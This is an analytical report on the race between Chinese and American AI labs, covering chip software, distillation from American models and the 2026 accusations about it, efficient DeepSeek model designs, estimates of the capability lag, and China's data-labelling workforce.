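China's engineers are probably more valuable here than in most other parts of AI research, because Chinese labs have to use several kinds of chip with immature software, while American labs can mostly rely on software that already works. But Pan and colleagues describe the skills needed to program these chips well as scarce, so a large supply of graduates helps only if some of them learn those skills.

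Kernel writing is also one of the easiest research jobs to automate, because a computer can check the result. The Shenzhen team and Huawei are already building tools that write kernels, so Chinese engineers are helping to automate a job in which their numbers have been an advantage.

Agents still benefit from what those engineers know. Pan and colleagues report that an earlier system, AgenticCANN, succeeded on 57 percent of simple kernels without experts' notes on the hardware and 86 percent with them. It succeeded on only 56 percent of kernels that combine several operations. Huawei's newer system collects its own notes from past attempts, and people review them before they become part of its shared reference. Once someone has written or approved a note, every copy of an agent can use it, so this work needs a few experts rather than thousands of engineers. The hardest people to replace may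 be those who can find a fault like the one that made Yu's model give wrong answers without crashing, or who can keep thousands of Ascends working through a long training run.

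## How much do Chinese labs depend on American models?

Chinese developers use American models to write code, to help with research and to produce training data for their own models. They could replace the coding tools fairly quickly, though the replacements would be somewhat worse. The training data probably saves them a lot of compute, though nobody has measured how much. But a Chinese lab that trains a model on answers from American models still needs its own chips to use that model for automated research.

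### Coding tools

Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, for national security reasons. Its coding agent, Claude Code, became popular with programmers in China anyway, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026).

At least one leading Chinese developer seems to have relied on an American model. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused MiniMax of using Claude Code to write, analyse and refine its own software. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 percent of its new code. If the agencies are right, an American model may have written part of that code.

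Chinese employers have begun to impose their own limits. In July 2026 Alibaba told staff to stop using Claude Code for work and to remove Claude models from company computers, according to *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees* (Hsiao, 2026). Developers had found features in the program that could identify users in China or at Chinese research labs. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, said the features were part of an experiment to stop unauthorised resale and protect Claude from copying, and that Anthropic had already planned to remove them. Alibaba classed the program as high-risk and directed staff to its own coding tool, Qoder, according to *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

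The ban on Claude Code at Alibaba took effect on 10 July, only a week after it became public. Alibaba evidently thought its engineers could manage without the tool, although nobody outside the company knows how much the switch slowed them down. The gap between American and Chinese models is probably largest on difficult programming. In the *AscendGYM* tests, for example, GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for more tasks than the Chinese model GLM-5.3. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers build on Chinese models because these are already good enough for many commercial products.

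### Help with research

There is less evidence about how much Chinese labs depend on American models for research. In May 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese labs of using American models to speed up their own AI research, but gave no figures. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents. Some describe researchers using American models to write code and solve difficult problems. In one paper from February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem, then used the plans to train a smaller model to do the same job.

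Chinese labs also use their own models for research. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). None of this shows how much American models contribute to Chinese labs' research.

### From a teacher's answers to a student's training

In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described distillation as prompting one AI model for outputs that can be used to train another. Researchers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. In 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples.

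In this kind of training, the student receives a question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and predicts the next token. The training software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual token more likely. After enough examples, the student tends to approach similar problems the way the teacher did.

Training on a teacher model's solutions saves compute because finding a good solution takes much more work than copying one. Suppose a student model solves a type of problem once in 200 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. In reinforcement learning, it would generate about 2 million tokens per success. A teacher that can already solve such problems supplies a solution in 10,000 tokens. If a few thousand of these solutions raise the student's success rate to one in five, its own trial and error takes one-fortieth as many tokens per success.

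A lab can also reuse each answer, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that getting repeated use from one expensive query is what attracts developers short of compute. A teacher model can also remove errors from existing training data or grade a student model's attempts. CNAS points out that almost any model can check a sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works properly after a student model has rewritten it in another programming language.

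The chip time needed to generate the teacher's answers is a small part of what a Chinese lab saves by using them. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that 16 million exchanges with Claude, the number Anthropic attributed to three Chinese labs, came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. A thousand B300s running the 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example could generate that much in 4 to 12 days. Claude is probably larger, so it may have taken several times as long. Even so, a leading Chinese developer could easily spare the chips, but it lacks a model that can write such good answers. American companies needed years of experiments and training to build theirs.

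### What students fail to learn

Smaller student models fall further short of their teacher. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek-R1 with students that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on R1's answers. The sizes in the table are the number of weights each model uses to process a token. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
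|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests. Distilled models also tend to do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge, and some do well on popular benchmarks but are not as good in general. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

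Distillation is also a poor substitute for practice. A model trained to copy another model's correct solutions is shown few of the mistakes it will make itself, so it learns little about recovering from them. This probably matters more in research than in mathematics, because a researcher has to respond to experimental results that no stored answer could cover.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI said that Chinese actors had systematically targeted its models to recreate the whole process of training one, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* dates the accusations to 12 February. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not say who was responsible.

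On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more between 22 April and 5 June, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
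| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and they cover periods of different lengths. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of their value. At Lambert's ratio, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, so even the smallest campaign on the list could have produced a useful training set. But Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation is fairly harmless work in which a model uses many tokens to refine data a lab already has.

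The US government made the broadest claims. A White House memo in April accused groups mainly based in China of industrial-scale distillation. In September the three security agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said distillation was the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

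Some details in the agencies' advisory are hard to accept as written. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models whose answers DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both models first came out, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions.

The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and the White House had accused Moonshot by the end of July. Moonshot would have had only a few weeks to use the data, so the data may have improved the last stages of training but can't have been the basis of the model.

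### How much does distillation explain?

At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. In September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to hold back its AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

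Distillation is a standard technique, and companies often use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' output to build competing models. But breaking those terms is not necessarily theft. LawAI explains that American law protects trade secrets only if their owner makes reasonable efforts to keep them secret, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers.

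The same American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) makes the technical case for the second view. A teacher model's answers give a student model a useful start, but the largest gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Another model's answers can do harm at that stage. The difficult part is building varied practice problems and reliable ways to score them, which each lab has to do for itself. DeepSeek's original R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason by practice alone, although the result was less efficient and somewhat erratic.

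CNAS replies that the two stages depend on each other. A student model with a better start can solve more of the practice problems, so it learns more from each round. CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it didn't work. That is a good reason to think distillation is worth its cost, but a lab would use a cheap source of data even if it made only a modest difference.

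Directly measuring how much a Chinese model depends on American ones would require a lab to train it twice, once with data from American models and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models do better on coding and science than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because they learned from American models' answers or because their developers concentrated on commercially useful skills.

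The best estimates of how much compute distillation saves come from published examples. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, and by much more for a narrow skill such as competition mathematics. It doubts that the saving is large enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, and describes its evidence as patchy. Beren and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to, because a several-fold saving could matter a great deal without being the main source of Chinese progress.

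### Would stopping it add seven months?

IFP puts the American lead at roughly eight months now and writes that countering distillation could add about seven more. It attributes the seven-month figure to "a US industry estimate" and does not show the calculation. American AI companies would benefit from stronger action against distillation, so the figure deserves some suspicion.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each year, better methods triple what a given amount of training compute can achieve. If larger training runs contribute about another threefold increase, a year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute, and seven months to a 3.6-fold increase. By this rough calculation, a lab that lost a several-fold compute saving from distillation would fall behind by about seven months.

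The seven-month estimate assumes that the saving disappears completely and nothing replaces it. But Chinese labs could do more reinforcement learning, pay experts to write solutions, or use the best Chinese models as teachers. The last option is probably the easiest, because several of those models have already learned from American ones. The effect would also take time to appear, since the labs would keep the models and data they already have. Seven months is therefore plausible for a complete and lasting cutoff, but probably too high for anything the United States could achieve in practice. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plans in April would worry Chinese labs much.

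A lab that depends on American models' answers would also improve more slowly if American progress slowed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what Chinese labs can do with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States. If American labs stopped releasing better models, Chinese labs would soon have little left to copy and would have to rely on their own research. The more distillation has helped them so far, the harder it would be for them to overtake the United States.

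### Copying a researcher or renting one

Automation makes it much more important to distinguish a model's skill from the amount of labour it performs. Distillation can transfer some of that skill, but it doesn't provide the chips needed to run the model. In the national example, the United States progressed 5.6 times as fast as China under full automation, even though both countries were assumed to have equally good models.

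Renting an American model as a researcher would help China more, because the model runs on the American company's chips. Renting agents for 1,000 researchers at $2,400 per researcher per day, the median at OpenAI, would cost a Chinese lab about $880 million a year, but it could free the equivalent of 40,000 H100s for experiments and training. If Chinese labs could rent as many AI researchers as American labs run, the American advantage in the national example would fall from 5.6 to 3.2, because only the difference in experiments would remain.

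Chinese labs can't count on being able to rent American models as researchers. Anthropic already refuses to sell to them, and they would need far more output than they do for distillation. Ten thousand copies writing 50 tokens a second around the clock would produce about 16 trillion tokens a year, which is 40 to 100 times Lambert's estimate for the three labs. A customer of that size would be easy to detect. A lab that organised its research around rented copies could also lose most of its researchers in a day if the provider cut off access.

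American companies may also keep their best models to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Two months later it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, and Moonshot was soon accused of copying it. Companies have a strong reason to release models quickly because they need revenue to pay for chips. But they gain more from keeping a model private if it speeds up their own research. If research gets much faster, even a short delay in release could leave Chinese labs learning from a model far behind the best one.

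A shortage of chips also limits what a lab can copy. IFP points out that a small student model benefits less from a large teacher, so distillation will give Chinese labs less if American models keep growing and Chinese labs lack the chips to train and run equally large ones. Stealing a model's weights would avoid the losses of distillation, but the lab would still need enough chips to run the model.

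Chinese labs can already do much of this work with their own models. According to SCSP, Kimi K3 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Fable 5 scores 163. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so any lab in the country can run them and no American company can switch them off. If American companies cut off access to their own models, Chinese labs would therefore still have automated researchers, though somewhat weaker ones.

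## Can efficient methods make up for scarce compute?

Efficient methods make up for only some of China's shortage of compute. The best Chinese models of 2026 were four to nine months behind American ones by most estimates, while a tenfold gap in training compute alone would suggest a lag of about a year. Chinese labs also publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them on a much larger stock of chips.

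### Four ways to use less compute

Many leading Chinese models use only a few of their "experts", or groups of weights, for each token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, uses six of the 384 experts in each layer that has them, according to *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026). The model uses only 16 billion of its 552 billion weights to generate a token, so generating text takes about 3 percent of the arithmetic it would take if the model used every weight.

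Long texts require a lot of compute because attention normally compares each token with every earlier one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the models DeepSeek launched in April, describes two shortcuts. Some layers combine the notes on several neighbouring tokens into one entry (every four tokens, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*). They then score the entries, which takes little compute, and use only those with the highest scores. Other layers compress a much longer stretch of text into each entry and use every entry. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as the earlier V3.2, and its notes take up 10 percent as much memory.

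V4 saves memory by storing each of its experts' weights in 4 bits, a quarter of the 16 bits that used to be standard. Such coarse rounding can make a model less accurate, so DeepSeek also rounds the weights during the later stages of training, and the model learns to work with the errors. On current chips, the 4-bit weights don't speed up the multiplications.

V4.1-Flash saves more memory by letting groups of layers share one set of notes. It has another 196 billion weights in lookup tables, but reads only a few rows for each token. LMSYS (2026), which describes software for running the model, explains how to keep these tables in a server's ordinary memory. This frees up high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China.

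### From a technical report to AI researchers

Agents process much more text than they generate, so DeepSeek redesigned how V4.1-Flash handles its input. Most of a prompt passes through only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers. The upper layers compute the data they store about the prompt from layer 20's output, and they fully process only the last part of the prompt. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), this nearly halves the arithmetic needed to process a prompt.

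The AI researcher in the earlier examples reads ten tokens for each one it writes. The table shows how many weights each model would use for that work.

| | V4-Pro (April 2026) | V4.1-Flash (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used to read one token | 49 billion | 8 billion |
| Weights used to write one token | 49 billion | 16 billion |
| Total for ten tokens read and one written | 539 billion | 96 billion |
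| Tokens in the main training run | 33 trillion | 45 trillion |

V4.1-Flash does the same work with 5.6 times less arithmetic, an improvement that took about five months. Training it probably took less arithmetic too, about 45 percent as much as training V4-Pro. This estimate assumes that training arithmetic grows roughly with the number of tokens multiplied by the number of weights used for each token, and it counts all 40 layers because training has to run them all.

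These savings matter only if the more efficient model is as good. DeepSeek (2026) said that V4.1-Flash outperformed V4-Pro in tests by several parties, and it began sending V4-Pro's customers to the new model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes the improvement to better training data as well as the new design. It also reports that the model trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, which could be a serious weakness in a model used to do AI research.

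The notes also take up less memory. V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes of notes per token, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash and 1/437 as much as DeepSeek's first model. An agent's notes on 100,000 tokens take about 90 megabytes, compared with 39 gigabytes at the first model's rate.

In the earlier example, an H20 could run four copies that only write, and a B300 could run eight. Each token required fetching 5 gigabytes of weights and 5 of notes. If the notes took only 0.09 gigabytes, the H20 could run almost eight copies and the B300 almost 16.

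Smaller notes also leave room for more copies to share each fetch of the weights. If 100 copies shared a fetch instead of 20, the B300 could run about 73 copies, but the H20 would reach its arithmetic limit at about 15. A method that saves memory can therefore help the best American chips most. Models that use few weights per token would reach the arithmetic limit later.

### What the $6 million paid for

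DeepSeek became famous for efficiency with two older models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The roughly $6 million widely reported as the cost of building R1 covers only V3's final training. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek calculated the exact figure, $5.576 million, in its report on V3 by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

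If DeepSeek, like OpenAI in 2024, used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training, the experiments behind V3 would have cost about $50 million.

R1 was still an efficient model. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about a tenth as much compute as training OpenAI's o1, although the o1 figure is speculative and R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's models only on some tests. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which came out seven months before V3. If methods become three times as efficient each year, seven months of progress would explain a factor of about two in the tenfold difference.

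### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding how long ago an American model performed as well as a new Chinese one. Epoch AI makes this comparison with its Capabilities Index, while CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, uses its own set of benchmarks. Import AI (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open models with closed American ones on 70 narrow cybersecurity tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3 just after its release in July.

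| Estimate | Models | Ability measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4-Pro | Reasoning | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | V4-Pro | General | About 8 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | General | 4.4 to 5.3 |

DeepSeek and CAISI give different estimates of the same model's lag. DeepSeek's estimate is based on reasoning tests it chose itself, which probably suit its model better than CAISI's wider set. The lag also varies between fields. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

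Differences in test scores can make the lag look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models scored 6 percent below American ones in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China Daily put the difference at around 3 percent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). These figures measure differences in scores, not time. When models approach the maximum score on a test, even a large difference in ability may change the score very little.

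The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. scaling01 found Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind on an Artificial Analysis index that gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to similarly strong results in web design and in a general ranking.

### Is the lag growing?

In cybersecurity, open models lagged by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but by only 4 to 7 months in 2026. Chinese models also gained on American ones in the Bloomberg scores over the same period.

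The Capabilities Index gives less reason to expect China to catch up. scaling01 fitted separate trends to American and Chinese models and found that the Chinese trend never reaches the American one. On these trends, Chinese models in July 2026 were about where American models had been six months earlier. They would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. This forward lag is longer than the six-month backward lag because the American trend is rising faster. The result depends heavily on a few models, though, and the individual trends for Moonshot and Z.ai give a forward lag of a little under nine months.

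Nobody seems to have measured the lag yet for the models that both countries released in the autumn. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would be longer than the average since 2023 but well within the range of past lags.

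Release dates may also understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before its release to partners. scaling01 thinks longer safety testing in the United States could add another month.

### Ten times less compute, but not ten times less capability

Capability rises slowly with compute. By the rough calculation used earlier for distillation, better methods and larger training runs together multiply effective compute by nine each year. A lab with equally good methods and a tenth of the training compute would then be about a year behind. Chinese labs lag by six to nine months, which corresponds to only three to five times less compute, so they have somehow made up a factor of two or three.

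The short lag does not prove that Chinese methods are better than American ones, because Chinese labs could have kept up in other ways. A company with a tenth as much total compute can put a larger share of it into one important training run. ChinaTalk made this point in 2025, noting that even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. Chinese labs can also copy published ideas. Distillation alone could explain the whole difference if Epoch AI's several-fold estimate is right.

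The compute shortage limits how many people can use a model more than it limits the model's quality. When DeepSeek launched V4, it said V4-Pro would cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Digital Pakistan. It expected to serve only a limited volume of requests until Huawei shipped its new machines in large numbers, the South China Morning Post reported. By September, DeepSeek was charging half price at quiet times to spread demand across the day.

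DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He also estimated that Chinese labs needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result, because they trained models and used data less efficiently. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), has said the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

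Chinese executives have reasons to stress the shortage, since it can excuse high prices or win them government support. DeepSeek made a 75 percent price cut for V4-Pro permanent only a month after launch, before Huawei's machines were due in volume. It may have found more chips or been willing to earn less to keep customers. Still, a company with plenty of spare chips would have little reason to charge more at busy times.

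### Does scarcity produce better methods?

A shortage of chips gives engineers a strong reason to use them efficiently. Epoch AI suggests that it also makes companies more willing to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute. A company with a much larger training run loses far more if a new method fails, so it may prefer a proven one. DeepSeek has cut the memory its models need to keep track of earlier text in one generation after another, and the lookup tables in V4.1-Flash work from ordinary memory, which China can get much more easily than HBM. An American company with enough HBM would have had less reason to look for these savings.

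Some evidence suggests that the wider Chinese field has moved in the same direction. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the export controls of October 2022, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on efficiency, including making models smaller, running them faster and adapting them at low cost. But ChatGPT came out a month after those controls, and companies everywhere then needed cheaper ways to run language models, so the timing does not show that the controls caused the shift.

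American labs publish far less about their methods, so they may be just as efficient. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 probably has about 1.5 trillion. scaling01 also says that Kimi K3 gets less out of each token of reasoning. Both comparisons are uncertain because American companies keep the sizes of their models secret. If the comparisons are right, at least one leading Chinese model needs more compute than its American rivals for similar work.

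Finding a new method also uses compute. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek reports that it compared several 4-bit number formats, tested rounding at different points, and checked whether a simpler way of connecting layers made the model worse. DeepSeek had to run comparisons for each choice, and a laboratory with more chips can run more of them, and at larger scale. Many of the most important advances, including the Transformer design behind today's language models and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute.

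Once a method is public, it helps both countries. LMSYS published software support for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on the day the model was released. By November, *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* had built on the model's design and tested the result on Nvidia's GB200s, which American companies can buy freely but Chinese companies cannot. DeepSeek also uses American methods. It trains its models with Muon, a method for adjusting weights that Jordan and colleagues published in the United States in 2024, and uses a version of Nvidia's 4-bit format for its models' notes.

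A public method that halves the compute needed to run a model doubles what every company's chips can do, so the American lead stays at about 10 to 1. A Chinese company may still benefit more if the saving lets it do something that was previously impossible, such as using chips with little memory to serve agents with very long notes.

### When AI looks for the savings

Automated researchers could search for efficient methods in both countries. Karpathy's agent ran 700 short experiments in two days to find 20 improvements. A laboratory with ten times the chips could run 7,000 in the same time, or repeat the promising ones on larger models to see whether the gains last. The extra experiments would have diminishing returns, because the agent would find many of the easy improvements first. But the larger laboratory would probably still find more, and it could apply each one to more chips.

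A lab with few chips can compensate by choosing its experiments well. Automation could make that skill more common. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 already matched the best human expert's result with less than half the chip time. If any lab with a good model can choose experiments that carefully, Chinese researchers' experience of working with few chips will be less of an advantage. Chinese labs would also gain from such models if their own were good enough.

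The savings in V4.1-Flash reduce the compute needed for AI labour more directly than the compute needed for experiments. A Chinese laboratory could use them to run several times as many AI researchers on the same chips. But those researchers would still have to train models to test a new training method, and savings on the model's notes do little to reduce the compute for that. Methods that reduce training compute, as V4.1-Flash's smaller number of active weights probably does, would help with both labour and experiments.

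Automation may also make discoveries easier to keep secret. According to Epoch AI, ideas now spread partly through gossip among researchers and moves between companies. Copies of a model do neither, so fewer people might know about an important saving. Anthropic has already had evidence removed from METR's assessment because the evidence could help other developers speed up. Such secrets may not last, because a rival who knows that something is possible has a reason to keep looking. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

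Chinese labs could become more secretive too, and Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed models. Government policy still favours openness, and Jin and colleagues note that President Xi Jinping called for more open-source development at a conference in 2026. If Chinese labs stopped publishing, American companies would lose a free source of efficient methods. If both sides stopped, China would probably lose more, because its labs would have to find the same efficiency gains with about a tenth of the compute.

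## What do China's data labellers contribute?

Data labellers can reduce the trial and error needed to train a model, so a country short of chips might gain from having many labellers. China has at least 140,000, by official count, and many graduates who could do more skilled labelling. But nobody seems to have measured how much compute labellers save. Chinese labs also buy some of their hardest training material from American companies, and AI is taking over the simplest labelling.

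### From marked images to simulated offices

The oldest form of labelling is adding notes to raw data so that a model can learn from it. Zhou and Chen (2023) describe Chinese workers tagging pictures of cars, screening videos for violence and filtering audio for keywords. Training language models also requires people for other jobs at different stages. The quantities in the table come from ARI.

| Work | Stage of training | What the model does with it |
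|---|---|---|
| Filtering and sorting text | Pretraining, on trillions of tokens | Learns language and general knowledge |
| Writing expert answers | Fine-tuning, on millions of examples | Learns to answer in the same way |
| Ranking a model's answers | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Learns which kinds of answer people prefer |
| Building tasks with checkable results | Reinforcement learning on up to millions of tasks | Attempts the tasks and learns from its scores |

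Labs now pay most for the last kind of work. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, describes how much goes into one task. A boss tells an AI assistant only that they want to go to Shanghai next week to see someone. The supplier has to build a working copy of the company's email, calendar and booking systems, where the model can find out who the person is and when both are free. If the model sends an email, the other systems have to react as they would in a real office, and everything must reset before the next attempt.

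A program can check whether an email was sent but cannot easily judge whether a trip was well planned, so experts break that judgement into separate scoring criteria, sometimes more than a hundred for one task. Some suppliers buy the internal records of bankrupt companies to make their simulated offices more realistic. Chinese labs pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($140 to $420) for a single record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a complicated task.

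### What the government supports

China's National Data Administration announced in April 2024 that it would set up data labelling bases, according to Global Times' *China to build data labeling bases nationwide to promote AI devt* (2024). It chose seven cities, including Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei and Changsha. In January 2025, the NDRC, the country's main planning agency, published a national plan, *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025). The plan's target is for the labelling industry to grow by more than 20 percent a year up to 2027. Three years of 20 percent growth would make the industry about 1.7 times as large.

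Under the NDRC plan, labelling companies can get tax breaks for research, and local governments can give them vouchers for data, algorithms and computing power. The plan also provides for government purchases of labelling, joint training centres run by companies and colleges, and certificates for labelling skills. It includes no total budget. CSET, which translated the plan, thinks the government wants a high-tech industry of well-educated workers instead of a mass of poorly paid ones.

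Later policy fits that reading. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the data agency called for more industry experts to write example answers and score models' outputs. China Daily's *China launches new data pilots, tests token subscriptions* (2026) reports that in August the agency announced pilots in 32 more cities and said several ministries would improve university data programmes from bachelor's to doctoral level.

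By the end of June 2026, the seven original cities employed about 140,000 labellers and had labelled more than 119 petabytes of data, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). These are the data agency's own figures. The national workforce is probably larger, since Zhou and Chen estimated it in the hundreds of thousands in 2023.

The number of petabytes is a poor measure of the work's value. The 45 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's main training run would take up roughly 0.2 petabytes as plain text, so most of the 119 petabytes must be images, video or other bulky data. An hour of labelled video takes up far more space than a lawyer's scoring criteria, but the criteria might improve a language model more.

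### Pay and working conditions

Some of the simplest labelling went to poor counties. From about 2019, technology companies, charities and local governments opened labelling centres there to create jobs. By the end of 2023, 17 centres had employed about 5,800 people, nearly 70 percent of them women, according to 端傳媒's *教會機器認識蘋果之後，縣城「寶媽」被 AI 拋棄* (2026). Sixth Tone reported that labellers in one such county, Qingjian, earned 4,000 to 5,000 yuan a month, while a labeller in the rich city of Hangzhou could earn around 10,000. The work was still among the best paid in Qingjian. Zhou and Chen found that one vocational school told a whole class they could not graduate without completing a labelling internship.

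Specialists earn more, at least in regular jobs. A Shanghai recruitment scheme has supplied more than 1,600 AI trainers, whose median pay is 150,000 to 200,000 yuan a year, according to Yicai Global's *China Expands New Labor Brands Like AI Trainers to Boost Youth Employment*.

Piecework is less secure. Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert pay professionals such as architects and engineers to explain how they would do a task from their own work. Xpert claims to have more than 50,000 experts. A task can take several hours and usually pays 100 to 500 yuan. Under both companies' terms, the platform alone decides whether the work is good enough to pay for. Siriser also classes its contributors as business partners, so it owes them no social insurance.

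Subcontracting can leave very little money for the person who does the work. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) traces an order from a Beijing lab for 100,000 legal, medical and programming questions with answers. The lab paid 50 yuan per question, the first contractor passed the job on at 30 yuan, the second at 12 to 15, and the students who wrote the answers in their dormitories got 1.5 to 3. Labs usually check only 3 to 5 percent of a delivery, so contractors prepared the first 5 percent carefully and generated the rest with scripts.

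### How American labs buy expertise

American labs buy expert data mainly through specialised companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91 percent of it from companies that build general-purpose models, and paid about two-thirds of the total to its contractors. About 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week.

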